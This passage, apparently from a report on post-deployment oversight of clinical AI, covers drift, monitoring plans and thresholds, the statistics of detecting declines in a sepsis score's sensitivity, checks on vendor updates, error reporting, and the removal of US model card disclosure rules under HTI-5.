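Ordinary drift is harder to recognise. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a model for diagnosing COVID-19 that had an AUROC of about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use. Across four periods within those weeks, the AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74. This variation may not have been drift, though a hospital that looked only at the worst period might have thought the model was failing. If each period had 1,000 patients, 100 of them with COVID-19, chance alone could easily move the AUROC by 0.06 in either direction.

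A test can also become outdated when staff find new uses for the tool. A hospital might test a sepsis score only as a prompt for nurses, and staff short of beds might then start using low scores to decide who can go home. The software is the same, so the hospital will discover the new use only by asking staff how they use the score.

A tool can even appear less accurate because it is helping. For example, a score might predict which ward patients will need intensive care. Among 1,000 patients, 50 would need it if nobody intervened, and the score flags 40 of them along with 95 others. Its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 30%. If staff treat the flagged patients early and keep 20 of the 40 out of intensive care, the records will show only 30 transfers, 20 of them flagged. The sensitivity will then appear to be 67% and the positive predictive value 15%.

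If the vendor retrained the model on those records, the model would learn that patients like the 20 whom staff rescued are at low risk. It would then stop flagging them, and staff might stop treating them early. The hospital can reduce this danger by recording what staff did after each alert and by investigating any apparent fall in accuracy before anyone retrains the model. With sepsis, the bias can instead make the model look more accurate than it is, because an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that researchers use to define a case.

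### A monitoring plan

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that a hospital decide how it will monitor an AI tool before the tool goes live. An oversight group should approve what staff will measure, how often they will review it, how clinicians report incidents and what happens when the software changes. A named clinician should own the tool, and the hospital should keep its own record of the version in use.

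For a sepsis score in a hospital with 400 admissions a month, about 20 of them with sepsis, the plan might look like this:

| What to measure | How often | Who reviews it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data and number of alerts | Daily, automatically | Informatics team | No scores for an hour, or far more or fewer alerts than usual |
| Alerts answered, and alerts that were right | Monthly | Lead nurse and clinical owner | Fewer than 80% answered within 30 minutes, or fewer than one in four right |
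| Sensitivity in the latest 60 sepsis cases | Monthly | Analyst and clinical owner | 41 or fewer of the 60 flagged |
| Calibration, and results by patient group | Yearly | Oversight group | A difference too large to be chance |
| Software version and how staff use the score | Yearly and at every known change | Clinical owner | Any change that the last test did not cover |
| Reported errors | As they arrive | Clinical safety officer | One case of serious harm |

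The limits are only illustrative. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers still need to establish which measures should trigger action, and how to audit a tool when outcomes are delayed or rare. A hospital can still choose sensible limits, but there are no established ones for it to adopt.

A hospital shouldn't always switch off a tool that breaches a limit. Even if the score's sensitivity has fallen to 65%, it still flags 13 of the month's 20 cases. If nurses treat alerts purely as an extra prompt, the hospital may only need to warn them while it investigates, but if doctors take low scores as reassurance, pausing the score is safer. If the trouble began with an update, the best remedy may be to restore the old version, which is why *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals be able to roll back a model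 as well as suspend it.

Records of when people overrule the software can also show how much depends on human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on AI oversight, describes a pilot in which AI helps to decide in advance whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians' review. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Those requests were not necessarily AI errors, since a cautious system might pass every doubtful request to a person.

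### How to tell a real decline from bad luck

Suppose the score caught 80% of sepsis cases in the hospital's own test, but this month it caught 13 of 20 (65%) instead of the expected 16. If its true sensitivity were still 80%, it would catch 13 or fewer in about 9% of months with 20 cases. A hospital that checks monthly should expect about one such month a year by chance alone.

The same percentage becomes more worrying as cases accumulate:

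| Confirmed sepsis cases | Cases flagged | Chance of a result this low if sensitivity is still 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 (65%) | 8.7% |
| 40 | 26 (65%) | 1.9% |
| 60 | 39 (65%) | 0.5% |

The hospital also wants a good chance of noticing a decline that is real. The usual formula for the number of cases is

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to about 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 65%, n is about 63, or just over three months of cases.

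That assumes the hospital knows the old figure exactly. If the 80% came from a test on 246 cases, the hospital needs about 90 new ones. If it has no earlier test and compares one period with the next, it needs about 138 cases in each, or seven months of cases per period. A good test before launch therefore also makes later monitoring much quicker.

The plan's limit of 41 out of 60 comes from the same arithmetic. At any one check, a score that still had 80% sensitivity would breach the limit about 2% of the time, while a score whose sensitivity had fallen to 65% would breach it about three-quarters of the time.

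A collapse in sensitivity is much easier to detect than a moderate decline. If the score caught only eight of 20 cases in a month, the hospital should act at once, because a result that bad would have only about a one in 10,000 chance of occurring at the old sensitivity.

Waiting three months to confirm the smaller decline would mean about nine extra missed cases. The hospital can get an earlier warning by counting alerts, because it doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. If the score normally flags 54 patients a month and a broken laboratory feed cuts that to 27, a drop that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance. A steady number of alerts doesn't guarantee that the score still works, since it could be flagging the same number of patients but the wrong ones.

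Finding the missed cases takes the most work. In an average month at 80% sensitivity, four of the 346 unflagged patients have sepsis. If staff reviewed 50 of those patients' records at random, they would probably find none of the four. A more practical method is to apply a fixed definition of sepsis to every record automatically, then have a clinician check the possible cases.

### When the vendor changes the model

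Updates need a different check, because a new version can suddenly change a tool's performance. The hospital can keep a set of cases and run both the old and new versions on them before switching.

Suppose a hospital tests the old and new versions of a tool on the same 246 sepsis cases. The old version catches 197. The new one catches five that the old one missed but misses 20 that the old one caught, so its sensitivity is 74% instead of 80%. If the two figures came from different patients, that difference could be due to chance. But because the patients are the same, the hospital can look at the 25 for whom their results differed. If neither version were better, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about once in 250 comparisons. The hospital can therefore spot the problem before any ward uses the update.

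A predetermined change control plan, agreed with FDA, lets the maker of an AI device change it without a new submission each time. The plan assesses how the changes could affect the device's benefits and risks. Hospitals get improvements sooner this way, and it is safer than letting makers change whatever they like. But FDA agrees to the plan before the new version exists, so the maker judges whether that version passes. A hospital still needs to know when the new version arrives and to do its own comparison with the old one.

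In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real-world use, including what data to collect and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties for hospitals or manufacturers.

### How much monitoring happens

In the American hospital survey for 2024, 58% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked most or all of their models after putting them into use. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, however, asserts that most deployed tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Both could be true, because a hospital could answer yes to the survey after checking its models only once. Ashish Atreja, a former hospital chief information officer who now runs a health AI company, says in TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026* that most organisations have no way to monitor their models continuously.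 His company might benefit from that concern, but he has also run a hospital's systems.

Clinicians often seem to have a smaller role after launch than before it. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool afterwards. This is not enough to show that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live, as Yesil concludes. Researchers often write up a project soon after launch and may leave out arrangements that exist, and 12 studies are too few to represent hospitals in general. Still, if continuing oversight were a normal part of these projects, at least one of the studies would probably have described it.

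*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, an NHS study, found a similar weakness when it applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two AI deployments. When the tools went live or began a pilot, the items on procurement and information governance were more complete than those on local validation, monitoring and rules for stopping. The sample was small, and the researchers did not test whether different assessors would score the deployments alike. But the pattern is plausible, because a hospital needs a contract to buy software but can start using it without setting rules for stopping.

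Scribes are a particular concern because studies of them have often measured efficiency rather than the accuracy of the notes. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a project that monitored a scribe across 20 clinicians and 8,527 visits. The project tracked documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians also focused on efficiency, and reported occasional inaccuracies without a systematic way to describe or resolve them. A hospital that monitored a scribe in either way could learn whether it saves doctors time, but not how often its notes are wrong.

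The same paper offers evidence that fuller monitoring is possible. Its researchers combined controlled experiments, live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and cost tracking for an AI agent inside the patient record, a combination they consider new. One organisation managed this, but a small hospital might struggle to.

### Reporting errors

Some researchers call the ongoing monitoring of AI "algorithmovigilance", after pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs for side effects. Drug monitoring depends heavily on doctors' reports of suspected harm. Hospitals need such reports for AI too, because a clinician may notice a fault that nobody thought to measure, such as a score that belongs to another patient.

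American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, but can choose whether to report malfunctions that harmed nobody. These rules work better for a pump that breaks down than for a score that misses sepsis. A score with 80% sensitivity is expected to miss 20% of cases, so a single miss isn't a malfunction, and a doctor may reasonably see nothing to report. Missing 35% of cases every month would be a problem, but the hospital can find it only by counting how many cases the score catches and misses.

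These rules don't cover software that isn't a medical device. If an AI scribe records an allergy the patient doesn't have, the doctor can tell the hospital or the vendor, but the device rules don't require anyone to tell FDA. Other hospitals using the same scribe may never hear about it.

Reports also can't provide an error rate. If one tool has ten reports and another has two, the first might be worse, more doctors might use it, or its errors might be easier to notice. Reports are mainly useful for showing what kind of error is possible, so that the hospital can look for more cases. To make that search easier, a report should record the output, the time, the software version and what the clinician did next.

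Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, proposes that responsibilities for clinical AI should cover its whole life and include investigating incidents, communicating with patients and giving them ways to seek redress. Agyei notes that the law does not already impose all of these duties. Telling patients is easy to overlook. If a faulty score delayed treatment for six people, fixing it would protect future patients, but those six would still not know why they became so ill unless someone told them.

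### Model cards and the American disclosure rule

Clinicians can't act on any of this unless someone tells them about it. One way to tell them is through a model card, a short standard document that explains what a model is for, what data its developers used, how they tested it and how well it performed. The California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels in a letter to the federal government.

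For nearly two years, American rules required something similar for many of the tools in patients' records. In late 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic record software, finalised a rule known as HTI-1. It required developers of certified software to disclose 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) lists the training data, fairness tests, external validation, performance and a maintenance schedule among them. Developers also had to identify and reduce each tool's risks.

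Developers had until the end of 2024 to provide the information in plain language, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that they could put it behind a link instead of displaying it beside the tool. The rule also set no minimum for accuracy, so a developer could comply by fully describing a poor tool.

The rule potentially reached almost every American hospital. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system in 2024.

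In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove these requirements as part of a broader deregulation called HTI-5. The whole proposal received more than 6,400 comments, and the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the model card requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. After the comments, ONC removed 14 of 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned, but it still removed the model card requirements.

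The final HTI-5 rule came out on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. It removes the duties to disclose source attributes and to manage predictive tools' risks. The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that the rule also ends annual review requirements.

Developers may keep publishing model cards voluntarily. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that they may still have obligations under contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law. But a hospital that wants an up-to-date card for a tool that FDA doesn't review will now probably have to require one in its contract.

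### Do clinicians read model cards?

ONC's main reason for removing the requirements was developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is believable, since a doctor with a deteriorating patient is unlikely to read 31 facts about a score. But the developers had an interest in ending the requirements, and their reports don't show whether clinicians considered the information useless or never found it. Only two years earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to ask their leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

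The number of clinicians who open a card is also a poor measure of its value. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters made this point to ONC, arguing that the real readers are the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. If a pharmacist on an AI committee reads that the developer never tested a score on children, and the hospital then keeps the score off the children's ward, the card has protected the children there even if no doctor on the ward has opened it.

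This is a good argument for keeping model cards, but they would do little to help a doctor who assumes that someone has tested the score she uses, because she needs something much shorter.

### What a notice in the record could contain

A hospital could put a notice beside the score, with the most important line always visible and the rest one click away. For the invented sepsis score, it might read:

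> **This tool was tested at this hospital and last checked in September 2026.**
> Version 2 is for adults on general wards and has not been tested in maternity.
> It flagged 49 of the latest 60 sepsis cases and missed 11.
> About 7 in 10 alerts are false alarms. A low score does not rule out sepsis.
> The clinical safety officer takes reports of wrong or strange scores on extension 4417.

The notice gives counts because "missed 11 of 60" is harder to misread than "sensitivity 82%". The date lets a doctor see when a check is overdue. The software could also replace the first line with a warning if nobody has checked the score for six months.

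The notice matters most when the news is bad. A hospital that hasn't tested the score should display "Not tested at this hospital", followed by whatever the vendor has shown elsewhere. This would correct the doctor's assumption that the score was properly tested, and do so when she is relying on it. Managers may dislike the notice because it is embarrassing and a patient's lawyer could quote it, but a hospital that is unwilling to display it should reconsider displaying the score.

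Notices could also do harm. Clinicians might trust a score too much because it has been tested, or ignore a useful one because it hasn't. They would soon stop paying attention to a notice that never changes. The hospital could therefore show the full text when a clinician first uses the tool, and again when the tool's version or test results change.

In Geneva, Bjelogrlic and colleagues asked their panel of hospital staff, patients and students about AI transparency. Of 29 respondents, 25 rated it important or very important, although 13 had never come across the idea. The topics they raised most often included where information came from, what kind of data the AI used, and whether AI was involved at all. The panel had volunteered for workshops on AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. Their ratings also don't show whether staff would read a notice about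 AI during a busy shift.

None of the studies discussed here tested whether a notice like this one changes how often clinicians follow wrong advice. The closest is the trial of traffic-light ratings for ChatGPT's recommendations, but those ratings warned physicians about particular answers. A notice about a sepsis score would describe its overall record, so a doctor could know that the score misses 11 cases in 60 and still not know whether it has missed sepsis in her patient.

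On present evidence, training does not replace a notice. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of training in AI. In Geneva, a technical briefing of up to 20 minutes did not substantially change how much transparency participants wanted. Both taught people about AI in general, and a hospital might do better to teach staff the known weaknesses of the tool they use. For example, a nurse who knows that the sepsis score stays low when vital signs are entered late will know when to distrust it.
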